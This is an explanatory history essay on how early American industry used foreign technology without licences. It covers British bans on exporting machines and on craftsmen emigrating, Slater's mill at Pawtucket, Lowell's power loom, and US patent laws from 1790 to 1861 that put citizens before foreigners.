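# Copying and unlicensed use of foreign technology in the rise of American industry

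## The claim that America industrialised by copying, and the law behind it

In 1789 the United States was a country of farmers that bought much of its manufactured goods from Britain. By 1851, when American firms showed their machines at the Crystal Palace exhibition in London, the British press was writing about an "American system of manufacturing". Much of the technology behind that change came from Europe, and Americans often used it without the inventors' permission. They built machines to British designs and hired craftsmen whom British law forbade to emigrate. American publishers reprinted British books and had no legal duty to pay the authors. In the First World War the federal government seized German chemical patents, and in the Second it took German books and industrial research.

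People cite this history for different purposes, and they do not always make the same claim about it. Some economists use it to argue that poor countries should be free to ignore foreign patents, and critics of American trade policy use it to answer complaints about Chinese copying. More recently, people have cited it in the dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted works without a licence.

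### Weak, middle and strong forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that American firms often used foreign technology and foreign works without permission. Hardly anyone disputes this. Peng, Ahlstrom and colleagues, who compared American and Chinese policy in 2017, call the United States "a leading IPR [intellectual property rights] violator during the nineteenth century". Steven Tepp, a consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce who wants China to enforce foreign rights more strictly, concedes much the same about American attitudes before 1891. But the word "violator" goes further than the weak claim, because it implies a right that often did not exist under American law.

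The middle form of the claim adds that copying sped up American industrial growth. *US to China*, an Associated Press story on Fox Business, makes the usual popular claim that illicit practices "helped America leapfrog European rivals". Testing this causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened if Americans had paid for licences or designed their own machines. That comparison is hard to make, and people tend to argue from timing instead. Sprigman, in *How to Copy Right*, reposted an exchange from *Foreign Affairs* in which Tepp argued that American creative industries boomed only after Congress began to protect foreign authors in 1891. Sprigman and his co-author Kal Raustiala replied that the country was already one of the richest in the world by then, and that Tepp had no evidence that the statute caused the boom. The reply seems fair, but the same objection applies to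 the claim about copying, since the country's growth while it copied does not show that copying caused the growth.

The strong form of the claim is that American growth depended on copying, and that weak protection is therefore good policy for any country that is catching up. The economist Ha-Joon Chang comes closest to arguing the policy half. His *The real lesson for developing countries* (2002) calls for the World Trade Organization to let poorer countries keep "less stringent patent laws". His case rests partly on fairness. *Intellectual Property Rights and Economic Development*, his paper for the United Nations Development Programme's 2001 report, argues that rich countries should not demand a standard they ignored at a similar stage. That could be right even if copying had done nothing for American growth. Some of his best evidence also comes from Switzerland rather than America. Switzerland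 had no patent law until 1888 and only a narrow one until 1907, and Chang cites the economist Eric Schiff's finding that this gap, on balance, helped Swiss industry. Techdirt's *Yes, The US Industrial Revolution Was Built On Piracy And Fraud* (2013) uses the same American history to argue against stronger patents and copyrights in the United States today.

The main objection to the strong form comes from the economic historian Zorina Khan, whose *Looking Backward* (2010) describes early American patent rights as the strongest in the world and American copyrights as among the weakest. If that is correct, the United States is a poor precedent for weak patents, whatever it suggests about copyright. Khan does think it "very likely" that copying foreign works helped the country at first, while it imported more cultural works than it exported. She also does not want uniform rules for everyone.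 Her *IP Rights and Economic Development* (2007) finds ample precedent for leaving particular industries outside the patent system and favours wide copyright exceptions for schools and universities.

### What the law protects

A patent is an exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, fourteen years in the early United States. In return the inventor supplies a description, which anyone may use once the term ends. Copyright is an exclusive right to copy and publish a work such as a book or a map, and it covers the author's expression but not the ideas or facts. A trade secret is valuable information that a firm keeps from its rivals, and it lasts only as long as the secrecy does. Ben-Atar (2004) points out in *Trade Secrets* that secrecy suits a process better than a machine, because a buyer can take a machine apart. Eighteenth-century firms often protected their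 secrets by keeping outsiders out. The manufacturer Robert Owen remembered the English cotton mills of the 1780s as "closed against all strangers".

All of these rights differ somewhat from ownership of an object. In Ben-Atar's example, the owner of a stolen axe can no longer use it, whereas an inventor can go on using a machine that others have copied. The inventor loses exclusivity and therefore some profit, while the public usually gets lower prices. The harm to the inventor depends on how much he would otherwise have earned from sales or licence fees. A British inventor with no way of selling in America might have lost very little.

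### Rights that stop at the border

Patents and copyrights are territorial, meaning that each binds only within the country that grants it. Suppose that in 1800 an inventor holds a patent on a spinning machine in England and nowhere else. A mill owner in Manchester who builds the machine without a licence infringes the patent, but one in Massachusetts who builds it from the same drawings does not, because the English patent has no force there. As Khan states the rule, an American could use a foreign idea without paying for a licence but could not patent it. An English patent did not even cover Scotland or Ireland. It cost about £100, and an inventor who wanted protection in all three countries paid more than £300.

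Because patents are territorial, the English inventor in this example would ordinarily have needed an American patent to make the copying unlawful. But from 1793 until 1836 Congress reserved patents for citizens and, later, some foreign residents, so an inventor who stayed in England could not ordinarily get one.

In the 1850s, the US Supreme Court considered in *Brown v. Duchesne* whether an American patent covered equipment on a visiting foreign ship. A French schooner, the *Alcyon*, had sailed into Boston with a gaff-saddle, a fitting for one of her spars, of a kind on which an American named Brown held a patent. The justices found no infringement, provided that the owner had installed the fitting in a foreign port and that the law of the ship's own country allowed it. Chief Justice Taney called Congress's power over patents "domestic in its character" and held that it did not extend beyond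 the country's borders. An English court had decided the other way in the case of a Dutch ship whose screw propeller was patented in England but free for anyone to use in Holland. Parliament then changed the law in 1852 to exempt visiting ships, except those of countries that refused British ships the same exemption.

Territoriality leaves open how a country treats foreigners who apply for its patents. Countries that joined the Paris Convention of 1883 adopted national treatment, a promise to give foreigners the same patent rights as citizens. Article 2 of the *Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property* gives nationals of each member country, in the other member countries, "the advantages that their respective laws now grant" to their own nationals. A country could keep this promise while protecting very little. Chang notes that Switzerland could sign with no patent law at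 all, since it treated foreign and Swiss inventors alike by giving patents to neither. The American delegates had objected to national treatment, under which a foreigner could not demand the rights he had at home, but the Senate ratified the convention in 1887. An inventor still had to apply separately in each country.

### Four kinds of conduct under one word

Writers on both sides call all of this "piracy", and the word runs together acts that the law treats very differently.

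Much of the early copying broke a foreign ban on exports or emigration. Britain banned the recruitment of skilled workers for jobs abroad from 1719 to 1825. It banned the export of tools for wool and silk in 1750 and for cotton and linen in 1774, and by 1781 the ban covered "any machine, engine, tool, press, paper, utensil or implement whatsoever". Controls on machinery exports lasted until 1842. The penalty for exporting textile machinery was a £500 fine and forfeiture of the equipment. These laws were meant to protect British industry as a whole and, unlike patent laws, applied to a machine whether or not anyone held a patent on it.

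*US Path to Wealth and Power* (Ben-Atar 2005) shows how such a ban worked on both sides of the Atlantic. In 1783 an Englishman named Benjamin Phillips bought a carding machine and three spinning machines, took them apart, and shipped them to Philadelphia in crates marked as Wedgwood china. He died on the way. His son could not put the machines together and sold them to Joseph Hague, who assembled them but could not make them run properly. Two other Englishmen later acquired the machines and sent them back to England. Hague went back to England himself and smuggled out a new carding machine, for which the Pennsylvania legislature gave him a prize of $100 in October 1788. Yet Pennsylvania imposed a similar ban that same year, with fines and jail terms for anyone who exported machines or tried to lure craftsmen out of the country.

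The Phillips machines also show the importance of know-how, the practical skill that drawings and shipped machines don't supply. Samuel Slater and Francis Cabot Lowell matter so much in this history because they brought British textile know-how to America largely in their heads.

The Massachusetts mill owner, by contrast, used what his own country's law left unprotected, as did the publishers who reprinted British books. In the Copyright Act of 1790, Congress had expressly exempted works by foreigners who lived abroad from the ban on unauthorised reprinting. The reprinters were therefore acting within the law, even if one thinks the rule unjust.

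Infringement in the ordinary sense requires a right that domestic law recognises. An American who built a machine infringed if someone else held a valid American patent on it, wherever the idea had first come from. Building a loom copied from England was otherwise legal under American law, but patenting it meant swearing a false oath, because applicants had to swear that they were the original inventors. After 1793 officials registered patents without examining them, and Ben-Atar thinks most applications may have been for devices already in use.

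In wartime, the American government itself seized German chemical patents under a statute that authorised the seizure. American law had granted these patents, so their German owners lost rights that English inventors in 1800 had never had in America.

### Ben-Atar's *Trade Secrets*

The main modern history of the early period is *Trade Secrets*, by Doron Ben-Atar, a historian at Fordham University, which runs from the colonies to the age of Andrew Jackson. Ben-Atar argues that officials, private societies and individual Americans all encouraged people to smuggle machines and craftsmen out of Europe, while the young republic was setting new standards for protecting inventions. England gave importation patents to people who brought in a foreign device, whether or not they had invented it. The American act of 1790 was stricter, and gave patents only for inventions that were new to the world.

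*A U.S. Technology Double Standard* (2004), an extract from the book published in The Globalist, calls this policy "Janus-faced" because officials disowned the smuggling in public while helping it in private. One of Ben-Atar's examples is Thomas Attwood Digges, a Marylander who recruited artisans in England and Ireland in violation of British law. In 1792 Digges had 1,000 copies of Alexander Hamilton's *Report on Manufactures* printed in Dublin, hoping to draw skilled workers to America. George Washington later praised "his activity and zeal (with considerable risque)" in sending over artisans and machines.

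The two faces are less contradictory than the label suggests, because the same statute could set a high standard of originality and still allow a great deal of copying. Congress refused importation patents, so no importer could lawfully monopolise a British machine, and every American was free to build it. Ben-Atar himself observes that the patent system sanctioned copying so long as no single importer had exclusive rights to the result.

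He has strong evidence that Americans in and out of office encouraged smuggling, including letters, prizes and the complaints of a British consul. His evidence is weaker for the causal claim in the 2005 paper, where he calls lax enforcement "the primary engine of the American economic miracle". He points to the cotton, glass, paper and steel industries, which all began with European know-how. This shows where the technology came from, but not how much slower growth would have been if Americans had paid for it. "Lax enforcement" is also an odd name for most of what he describes, because before 1836 American law gave foreign inventors very few rights to enforce. Later in the same paper he says that the key to American success was the immigration of millions of skilled people, a different explanation that need not involve infringing anyone's rights.

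Ben-Atar also has reservations about the strong form of the claim. He advises developing countries to pay lip service to intellectual property agreements and enforce them sparingly. But he warns that these countries will not prosper "through piracy alone", since most lack the money and the scientific base to build on what they copy.

The main American cases extend well beyond the period of his book, and the kind of conduct changes from one to the next.

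| Period | What Americans used | Main kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1789–1815 | British textile machinery and know-how | Breaking British export and emigration bans; using what American law left unprotected |
| 1790–1861 | Foreign inventions, under patent laws that favoured citizens | Using what American law left unprotected |
| 1790–1891 | British books | Using what American law left unprotected |
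| First World War | German chemical patents | Government seizure |
| Second World War to the late 1940s | German books and industrial research | Government seizure |

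## Textile machinery taken from Britain, 1789 to 1815

People who say that American industry began by copying usually have cotton in mind. In the late 1780s British mills spun cotton yarn by water power, and nobody in the United States could do it successfully. By 1815 New England had well over a hundred cotton mills, and a company at Waltham, Massachusetts, was also weaving by power. Most of the credit for bringing the British machines over goes to Samuel Slater, an English mill supervisor who emigrated in 1789, and Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant who visited British mills in 1810 and 1811. The popular account that each man brought the plans over in his memory is closer to the truth for Slater than for Lowell, and even Slater needed a good deal of help.

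### What Britain banned, and how well the bans worked

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major British laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of craftsmen and the export of machinery. One of them, which Jeremy dates to 1749 and other writers to 1750, extended the ban on recruiting craftsmen to every British and Irish trade.

The heaviest penalties fell on recruiters. Under the 1749 act, anyone who enticed a craftsman abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for a first offence. The Irish Parliament set the same penalty for enticing textile workers in 1785. If a British envoy warned a craftsman working abroad to come home and he did not obey within six months, he forfeited his property in Britain and his right to inherit there.

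To reduce unemployment, Parliament exempted some kinds of cards, the wire-toothed brushes for combing wool and cotton, from its export ban. Pennsylvania also exempted cards from its 1788 export ban, after the merchant Thomas Fitzsimons told the legislature that Philadelphia made enough of them "to serve all the continent".

Sources disagree about how well Britain enforced its bans on exporting machinery. According to *Father Of Our Factory System*, a popular life of Slater in American Heritage, British agents and the Royal Navy stopped almost every smuggled shipment. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which had a large part in coordinating the bans. He found that the policy grew steadily more contradictory and that officials could not enforce it, despite their ingenuity. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance,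 according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article. Insurers would hardly have sold this cover if the navy had been catching nearly everything. But Jeremy's evidence runs to 1843, and smuggling may well have been harder in the 1780s, when several attempts failed.

People were harder to stop than machines, because a craftsman could claim some other trade. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He told his mother in a letter of January 1817 that he had answered with a line from Samuel Butler's satirical poem *Hudibras*, saying that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it. The officers laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury, though emigrants had reason not to record it.

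In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard evidence on the bans on workers' emigration and machinery exports, and Parliament repealed the restrictions on workers that year. Customs law still controlled machinery exports, with the Board of Trade ruling on individual applications, until Parliament ended the controls in August 1843 (some accounts give 1842).

### Rewards, agents and Hamilton's Report

While Britain tried to keep its textile machines from leaving the country, American legislatures were offering money for them. In 1786 Massachusetts granted £200 to support two Scottish mechanics, Alexander and Robert Barr, who were building carding and spinning machines at East Bridgewater. In 1790 the state gave £1,000 to a cotton company at Beverly that had already spent £4,000. The company then began to make cotton goods, though "with very imperfect machinery", according to Chest of Books' *Cotton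 Manufacture*.

Pennsylvania's reward of October 1788 had the largest consequences. According to Jeremy, the statute awarded £100 to John Hague. Ben-Atar mistakenly names Joseph Hague as the winner and gives the sum as $100. Jeremy was not sure whether Joseph and John were the same man, but they were brothers. In *Joseph Hague to John Adams, 13 May 1790*, Joseph told the vice president that his brother had learned in England how to make the machines, and that the citizens of Philadelphia had engaged him to build a carding engine and a spinning machine. Joseph offered to build better ones if he could have the exclusive benefit. He had read in a newspaper that the first person to introduce a machine would get a patent, but Congress had just refused to grant such patents.

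Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant, was the most persistent American organiser of such schemes. In 1787 he helped to found the Pennsylvania Society for the Encouragement of Manufactures, which opened a textile factory, according to mathewcarey.info's *Hamilton's Report on Manufactures*. The same year he engaged Andrew Mitchell to go to England and bring out models of the spinning machines of Richard Arkwright, the leading British cotton manufacturer. British officials seized the models before they left the country. American Heritage's claim that Thomas Jefferson, the American minister to France, was involved in smuggling of this sort is doubtful. Jeremy thought such conduct "quite uncharacteristic of Jefferson", and the one letter from Coxe that might settle the matter is missing.

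Coxe then turned to George Parkinson, an English weaver already in America who said he knew how Arkwright's machinery worked. In January 1790 they signed a contract. Parkinson would build a model of a water-powered mill for spinning flax and similar fibres, Coxe would pay for it, and the two would share the proceeds. Parkinson obtained an American patent on the machine in 1791, although its British origin was known. By then Coxe was Alexander Hamilton's assistant at the Treasury.

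Hamilton sent his *Report on Manufactures* to Congress in December 1791. He called the encouragement of new inventions, including foreign ones, one of the "most useful and unexceptionable" aids that government could give to industry. He had in mind cash rewards and temporary exclusive privileges. Congress already granted such privileges to inventors, and Hamilton would have liked to extend them to "introducers" of especially valuable foreign secrets, but he doubted that the Constitution gave Congress the power to do so. History News Network's *America's History of Industrial Espionage* quotes the passage as a call to reward people who brought in foreign secrets, but leaves out this doubt.

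Hamilton proposed a board of at least three commissioners with an annual fund to pay the passage of skilled workers in important trades and reward people who brought in useful inventions. He expected imported machines to be a large item in the fund's spending. He knew that manufacturing nations severely punished the export of machines, as he noted in the same report, and he recommended that the United States start doing so too, on the principle of reciprocity. Congress adopted most of his tariff proposals early in 1792 (Irwin 2021), but it never created the board.

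Manufacturers with money still had trouble judging whom to hire. *Industrial and Commercial Correspondence of Alexander Hamilton Anticipating His Report on Manufactures* (Cole, 1928) prints the letters that manufacturers sent to the Treasury while Hamilton was preparing his report. George Cabot of the Beverly company complained that he and his partners were at the mercy of "every pretender to knowledge" because they knew nothing of the business themselves. They had hired a number of Europeans, mostly Irish, and kept one. Hamilton had the same trouble with his own venture, the Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures at Paterson, New Jersey, whose promoters hoped to raise at least half a million dollars. The society employed Parkinson and other British mechanics, but it stopped manufacturing in 1796.

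### Slater at Pawtucket

Spinning means drawing a loose rope of fibres out thin and twisting it so that it holds together. The water frame, which Arkwright patented in 1769, drew out the cotton with pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one behind it. A revolving arm called a flyer then twisted the thread and wound it onto a bobbin without stopping. The spinning jenny was a cheaper, hand-worked machine, and the worker had to stop drawing and twisting to wind on each length of thread. Its cotton yarn was too weak for warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds under tension, but water-frame yarn was strong enough. One unskilled worker could spin 96 threads at once on a water frame, according to Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*.

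At fourteen Slater went to work for Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, at Milford in Derbyshire. Mill owners then had to build their own machines, so apprentices like Slater learned to make them as well as run them. By twenty-one he had supervised one of Strutt's mills and helped oversee the building of another cotton works. He decided to leave after reading in a newspaper about Pennsylvania's £100 reward. In September 1789 he sailed for New York dressed as a farmer. He carried no drawings and hid his apprenticeship indenture, the only paper that could incriminate him.

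Moses Brown, a retired merchant in Providence, had already spent heavily on machines that did not work. According to the Rhode Island Historical Society's *Almy & Brown Records* (1980), a guide to the firm's papers, Brown and his future son-in-law, William Almy, bought hand-powered machines from other manufacturers in 1789. They then leased an empty shed by the falls at Pawtucket to drive machines by water, and bought or built more. None of the machines ran well enough to make a business. Machinery by two Scots had also failed. In a letter that Cole printed, Brown told Hamilton that the two had taken their ideas "from Observation and not from Experience".

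Slater wrote to Brown on 2 December 1789, after three weeks at a New York workshop whose jennies he thought "not worth using". Brown offered him all the profits after interest and depreciation. The Rhode Island Historical Society notes that sources disagree on whether Slater built entirely new machines or altered Brown's old ones. In American Heritage's version, which seems the most likely account, he first condemned all of Brown's equipment and then agreed to use whatever parts would serve. Under the partnership agreement of April 1790, he was to build two carding machines, a drawing and roving frame to prepare the cotton, and two spinning frames. In return he got a dollar a day, half-ownership of the machines and half the net profits.

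Slater had help building the machines. He drew the parts in chalk on wood, and Sylvanus Brown, a local wheelwright, cut them out of oak. David Wilkinson, the son of an ironmaster, forged the spindle shafts and rollers. The gearing must have been the hardest thing to remember, since the frame works only if the rollers turn at the right relative speeds, and Slater had no tables to consult. His first carding machine failed because the cotton piled up on the cards instead of passing through. After some days he worked out that the wire teeth, which Pliny Earle of Leicester, Massachusetts, had made, stood too far apart and bent back under pressure. He and Earle beat them into shape with a piece of grindstone. Much of this story comes from Wilkinson family tradition, so the details may have been embellished. If it is broadly right, Slater rescued the machine because he could see why it was failing,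 an ability he had acquired by running such machines for years.

The first yarn is usually dated to 20 December 1790. According to the firm's records, however, Slater had water-powered machines running within about two months of his arrival, and the mill was hiring children full time by September, but the water-driven carding machine was not ready until December. Probably the spinning frames first ran on cotton carded some other way, and the whole process first ran on water power in December.

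Output was small at first. The mill began with four workers and had nine after a month, most of them children. In its first ten months the firm sold almost 8,000 yards of cloth, which weavers made from its yarn in their own homes. After twenty months the firm had 2,000 pounds of yarn it could not sell locally, and Brown warned Slater that he would "spin all my farms into cotton yarn". The partners found agents in other cities and opened a larger mill in 1793. American Heritage reports that good cotton cloth woven from English yarn had cost forty to fifty cents a yard and that Slater soon cut the cost to as little as nine cents. It gives no date for the lower figure, and cheaper raw cotton may explain some of the fall.

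Slater's own workers then spread the technology. By the end of the War of 1812 Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut had 165 mills between them, many founded by people who had worked for Slater. (Housman gives a figure of 167 textile mills in Rhode Island alone by 1815, so the two counts must have included different things.) Slater and his partners had tried to keep the technology from spreading. Before he would start, Slater insisted that Brown put the mechanic under bond not to copy the machines or describe them to anyone. In 1807 the firm turned away a prospective manufacturer who asked to look around.

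Slater infringed no patent. Arkwright's patent on the water frame ran out in 1783, and in 1785 an English court annulled his second one, which covered carding and other preparatory machines. By 1789 anyone in England could build the whole system without paying him. Slater saw this as a reason to leave, because new mills were opening everywhere and he would have needed more and more capital to compete. He did break the emigration law, which is why he disguised himself and told his mother only that he was going to London.

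It is hard to find an inventor whom Slater harmed. Arkwright no longer had any licence fees to lose, and Strutt called the Pawtucket yarn excellent when Slater sent him a sample. British firms that sold yarn and cloth in America did face a new competitor, although many American buyers still preferred imported yarn. Within four months Brown was proposing to ask Congress for higher import duties.

### Lowell, Moody and the power loom

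Cheap yarn made weaving the bottleneck. In 1809 Almy, Brown and the Slaters were still trying to use up surplus yarn on hand looms, without much success. A hand weaver raises some of the warp threads, throws a shuttle carrying the cross thread through the gap, and beats the new thread tight with a swinging bar called the batten. A power loom drives all of these motions from a turning shaft. The motions are hard to time, and if the shuttle is stuck in the gap when the batten swings, the warp threads break. Edmund Cartwright, an English clergyman, patented a power loom in 1785, but British mechanics took another twenty years or more to make it profitable. Robert Miller, a Scot, patented one of the improvements in 1796, a device that stopped the batten when the shuttle jammed.

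History News Network repeats the story that Lowell "talked his way into a number of British mills" and memorised the plans of Cartwright's loom. He certainly went looking for British technology. Jeremy counts his trip among the most effective industrial espionage of the period and says he obtained the power loom's design in 1810–11. Not every mill was closed to strangers, and one Norfolk manufacturer thought it safe to show visitors complicated machinery because it made "the difficulty of imitation appear greater".

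Lowell's work after he came home in 1812 suggests that he did not have complete plans for the loom. The best witness is Nathan Appleton, a Boston merchant who met him in Edinburgh in 1811 and later invested in his company. Appleton recalled that British makers kept the loom's construction very secret, and that Lowell learned what he could and meant to perfect it himself. Lowell experimented for months in a Boston store, with a hired man turning the crank. His loom did not run to his satisfaction until the autumn of 1814, some three years after the mill visits. It also differed from the English looms, notably in using a cam (a wheel of irregular shape) for its main movement. Appleton wrote decades later and admired his friend, so he may have exaggerated the loom's originality. But Lowell would not have needed so much time and experiment if he had memorized full plans.

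Lowell was a merchant with a gift for mathematics but no training as a mechanic, so he hired Paul Moody, an experienced Massachusetts machine builder. Moody took charge of the company's workshop and turned Lowell's recollections and sketches into a working loom. Nobody now knows exactly how much of the design was Lowell's and how much was Moody's. Moody also worked on the machines used with the loom. Warp threads need a coat of starch to withstand power weaving, so the company obtained a drawing of an English dressing machine designed by William Horrocks of Stockport, and Moody then improved the machine.

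Lowell and his partners founded the Boston Manufacturing Company in 1813. Its first mill, at Waltham, had about 1,700 spindles and turned raw cotton into finished cloth under one roof. Yarn from Pawtucket had gone out to hand weavers, and in Britain spinning and weaving were usually separate businesses. Combining them suited a country with few skilled hand weavers. The company kept to plain, coarse cloth that the machines could make in quantity, and neither this choice nor the combined mill came from Cartwright's loom design.

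The power loom also reached America through people other than Lowell. In the spring of 1814, a Delaware spinning firm, Duplanty, McCall & Co., looked for power looms and learned of three in Philadelphia. One belonged to Thomas Siddall, who had close ties to a group of immigrant families from Lancashire. An English engineer recognised the stopping device on Siddall's loom as the one Miller had patented in 1796. Siddall said his loom wove two or three yards an hour. If Lowell had stayed in Boston, power weaving would probably have arrived at about the same time, though perhaps not in a mill like the one at Waltham.

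Lowell would have broken British law if he took drawings out of the country, because the export ban covered designs as well as machines. The emigration acts did not apply to an American merchant going home, and no statute prohibited a visitor from memorizing what he saw. Cartwright's loom patents had expired by then, and Horrocks's, though still in force in Britain, did not apply in Massachusetts.

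The foreigners who lost sales to Waltham may not have been British inventors or even mainly British weavers. American imports of coarse cottons from India and China had stopped by 1816, which Jeremy thought needed close investigation. New tariffs and the wartime loss of British cloth also helped the New England mills, so it is hard to say how much the loom itself hurt any foreign producer.

### Why a drawing was not enough

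The main evidence that skilled people mattered more than plans comes from Jeremy's two articles and his later *Transatlantic industrial revolution*, which follows these technologies into the 1830s. In his account, while a technology is new to a country, someone who already understands it has to come with the machine. Once local mechanics have mastered the system, they can pick up later improvements from drawings, models or books.

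A spinning mule, one of the machines smuggled to Philadelphia in 1783, was useless without a mechanic who understood it. William Pollard, also of Philadelphia, got a little further with a design, applying in 1790 for an American patent on a spinning frame that he openly based on Arkwright's. Arkwright's machine had four pairs of rollers, but Pollard's apparently had only two, which would have severely limited how far it could stretch the cotton. Yet it included two later English improvements that wound the thread much faster. Pollard seems to have had good information about parts of the machine while missing something basic about how it worked.

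British manufacturers disagreed before the parliamentary committees of 1824 and 1825 about what a foreigner needed to copy a textile machine. Henry Maudslay, the leading London machine builder, thought that the French could copy improved machines from encyclopaedia drawings. Cotton manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought that a foreigner needed a full-size machine and that even a model would not be enough. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said that the French had already obtained English machines and "have failed in setting them to work". Each side had an interest, since the engineers wanted to sell machines abroad and many cotton manufacturers did not want foreign competitors to have them. Jeremy mostly agrees with the cotton manufacturers, because London engineers had built little textile machinery and he suspects Maudslay assumed that foreigners had abilities and precision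 tools like his own.

Simpler machines were easy to copy. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in England in June 1770, and by April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine was printing a picture and description of one by Christopher Tully, with several improvements on the patented design. Jeremy judges it close to the most sophisticated jennies of nineteenth-century England. A competent carpenter could build a jenny, whereas a water frame needed precise gearing and metal rollers. The argument that know-how mattered is therefore strongest for the more complicated machines, which the factories depended on. Waltham also fits Jeremy's account of the second stage. The company could work from only a drawing of Horrocks's dressing machine because it already had Moody and a workshop.

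American manufacturers also left out much of what they learned. Finishers of fine woollen cloth in the west of England might raise its surface with teasels as many as twenty-nine times, while an American dyeing handbook of 1815 prescribed three good passes for the best grade. Mills in the Philadelphia region had about 28,000 spindles in 1820, and Jeremy could identify the machine type for 5,728 of them, partly by estimating how many spindles each machine carried. Nearly half of those, 2,760, were on jennies, while 480 were on water frames and 1,668 on throstles, a modified version of the water frame. The jenny was out of date for cotton, but it was cheap and could spin ordinary woollen yarn, which the water frame could not. Thirty years after Slater, many manufacturers who could have had his water frame therefore had good reasons to choose the older jenny.

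## Patent law that put citizens before foreigners, 1790 to 1861

William Horrocks could not use the British patent on his dressing machine against the Waltham company, and American law gave him almost no way to get an American one. From 1793 to 1836, Congress allowed patents only to citizens and some foreigners who had settled in the country. It then opened them to all other foreigners but charged them at least ten times the citizens' fee, and it kept the higher fees until 1861. Meanwhile, American inventors could get patents cheaply and enforce them in federal courts.

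| Act | Who could apply | Citizen's fee | Terms for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | Anyone | About $4 to $5 | Same as for citizens |
| 1793 | Citizens | $30 | Excluded |
| 1800 | Also foreigners resident for two years | $30 | Oath that the invention was unknown in any country |
| 1832 | Also resident foreigners who intended to become citizens | $30 | Duty to exploit the invention within a fixed time |
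| 1836 | Anyone | $30 | $500 for British subjects, generally $300 for others; duty to put the invention on sale |
| 1861 | Anyone | $35 | Equal fees, if the foreigner's country did not discriminate against Americans |

### The 1790 act and imported inventions

In April 1790 the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to promote the progress of useful Arts*, which allowed "any person or persons" to petition for a patent. The secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general sat as a board, and any two of them could grant a patent if they thought the invention "sufficiently useful and important". Foreigners could apply on the same terms as Americans for three years, and then not again until 1861.

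While the bill was before Congress, the House struck out a section on importation patents, although President Washington had asked Congress that January to encourage "the introduction of new and useful inventions from abroad". The section, which Khan prints, would have treated the first person to import a machine "as if he were the original inventor".

Historians disagree about what the deletion achieved. Khan concludes that it required an invention to be new to the whole world. Edward Walterscheid, a historian of early patent law, pointed out that Congress had removed the permission to patent imported inventions but had not prohibited such patents. The act required an invention "not before known or used" but did not specify where, and in English law the "true inventor" could be the person who brought an invention into the country.

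The board's decisions give Walterscheid some support. In December 1791 it granted William Pollard a patent on cotton-spinning machinery, and the record described him as the assignee of Richard Arkwright, someone to whom Arkwright had transferred his rights. Pollard had waited more than a year, and Jeremy and his co-author Anthony Wallace suspected that the board was reluctant to offend Britain by rewarding a breach of its export laws. Yet in his report that same month, Hamilton wanted to extend exclusive rights to introducers, which makes little sense if they already had them. Probably nobody in the government had settled the question.

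### Citizens only, with exceptions

In February 1793 the U.S. Congress replaced the 1790 patent act with one that let only "a citizen or citizens of the United States" apply for patents. Representative Murray, who presented the amendments containing this restriction, seems to have thought that citizens could patent inventions already patented in Europe. The courts rejected that view. In an early case, *Rutgen v. Kanowers*, a federal circuit court held that a patentee had to be the original inventor "in reference to the whole world". In 1831 another circuit court, quoted by Khan, said that Congress had meant to reward "invention, not importation".

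In April 1800 Congress extended patent rights to foreigners who had lived in the United States for two years. They had to swear that, as far as they knew, nobody had known or used the invention in America or abroad, while citizens had to swear only that they believed themselves to be the true inventors. A New York circuit court thought in 1824 that the requirement was stricter for foreigners, but the Supreme Court decided in 1829 that Congress had meant to treat the two groups alike.

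On either reading, the two-year rule did little to help an established British inventor. He had to emigrate first, and his patent was void if the public already knew or used his machine when he applied. Anyone else needed "a special act of the national legislature", according to a Patent Office notice reprinted in IPMall's *Patent extracts from Journal of the Franklin Institute (1828-1837)*.

An act of July 1832 allowed resident foreigners who intended to become citizens to obtain patents, but required them to exploit the invention within a fixed time. In 1790 the House had rejected a Senate proposal that would have required all patentees to either work their inventions or license others to do so.

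### Fees by nationality

The Patent Act of 1836 ended the citizenship and residence requirements for patents but set fees by nationality. Citizens paid $30, British subjects paid $500, and other foreigners generally paid $300.

Scientific American's *Reform of the Patent Laws* (1853) attributed the $500 fee for British applicants to Britain's charging "such enormous patent fees to all applicants". The amounts roughly match, since an English patent cost £100, or about $490. But Britain charged its own subjects these fees too, whereas the American fee applied only to foreigners. The magazine thought the people behind the distinction had shown "a great deal of meanness". The case for the $500 fee weakened in 1852, when Parliament cut the initial payment to £25, with larger sums due after three and seven years. Congress kept the fee for another nine years.

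A foreign patentee also had to put his invention on sale within eighteen months, while a citizen could leave his unused. The courts softened this rule. In *Tatham v. Lowber*, an 1847 case that Khan cites, the court held that patentees need not prove that they had "hawked the patented improvement to obtain a market for it". Instead, the accused infringer had to show that the patentee had neglected or refused to sell at a reasonable price when someone asked. The duty to sell was probably a much smaller obstacle than the fee.

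In 1861 Congress raised the basic fee to $35, lengthened the term from fourteen years to seventeen, and repealed most of the discrimination against foreigners. Khan describes patent rights after that date as open to all nationalities on the same basis, except for caveats, which were notices that helped an inventor establish priority. But Congress repealed the higher fees only for inventors from countries that did not discriminate against Americans, so others could still face the old charges.

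### Patents without examination

The 1793 act also abolished the board, whose work had taken up too much of Jefferson's time as secretary of state. From then until 1836, a citizen who filed the right papers, swore the oath and paid $30 was entitled to a patent. The courts decided whether the invention was new, but only if someone raised the question.

*Making Patents* (Swanson, 2020) shows that officials resisted granting patents for copied inventions. William Thornton, who ran the patent office from 1802 to 1828, read the applications and tried to refuse those for inventions that were not new, although successive attorneys general told him he had no such power. He then began warning applicants by letter. When he had to issue a patent for an invention he did not believe was new, he sometimes called the recipient the "alleged" inventor or listed earlier inventions on the back, and one patentee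 sued him for libel.

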